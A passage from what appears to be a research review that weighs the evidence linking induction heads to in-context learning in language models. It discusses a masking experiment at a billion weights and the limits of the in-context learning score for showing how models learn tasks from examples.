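The 2022 case was weakest for large models, which had no ablations and few checkpoints. The masking experiment of Şahin and colleagues partly fills this gap, because suppressing copying in a model with a billion weights also removed the jump in its advantage on late words. At that size, two lines of evidence now link induction-style copying to the in-context learning score, instead of one. No comparable evidence is available for the model with 13 billion weights.

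The same experiment limits what the score can establish, because the masked model could still infer a task from a few examples, which is what many researchers mean by in-context learning. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that a different set of heads performs this kind of learning. Olsson and colleagues chose their score because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but warned that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours. The three lines of evidence in small models and the two at a billion weights support the claim that induction heads improve predictions late in a text. They provide much less evidence about how models learn a task from examples, where the evidence from larger models now favours a separate mechanism.
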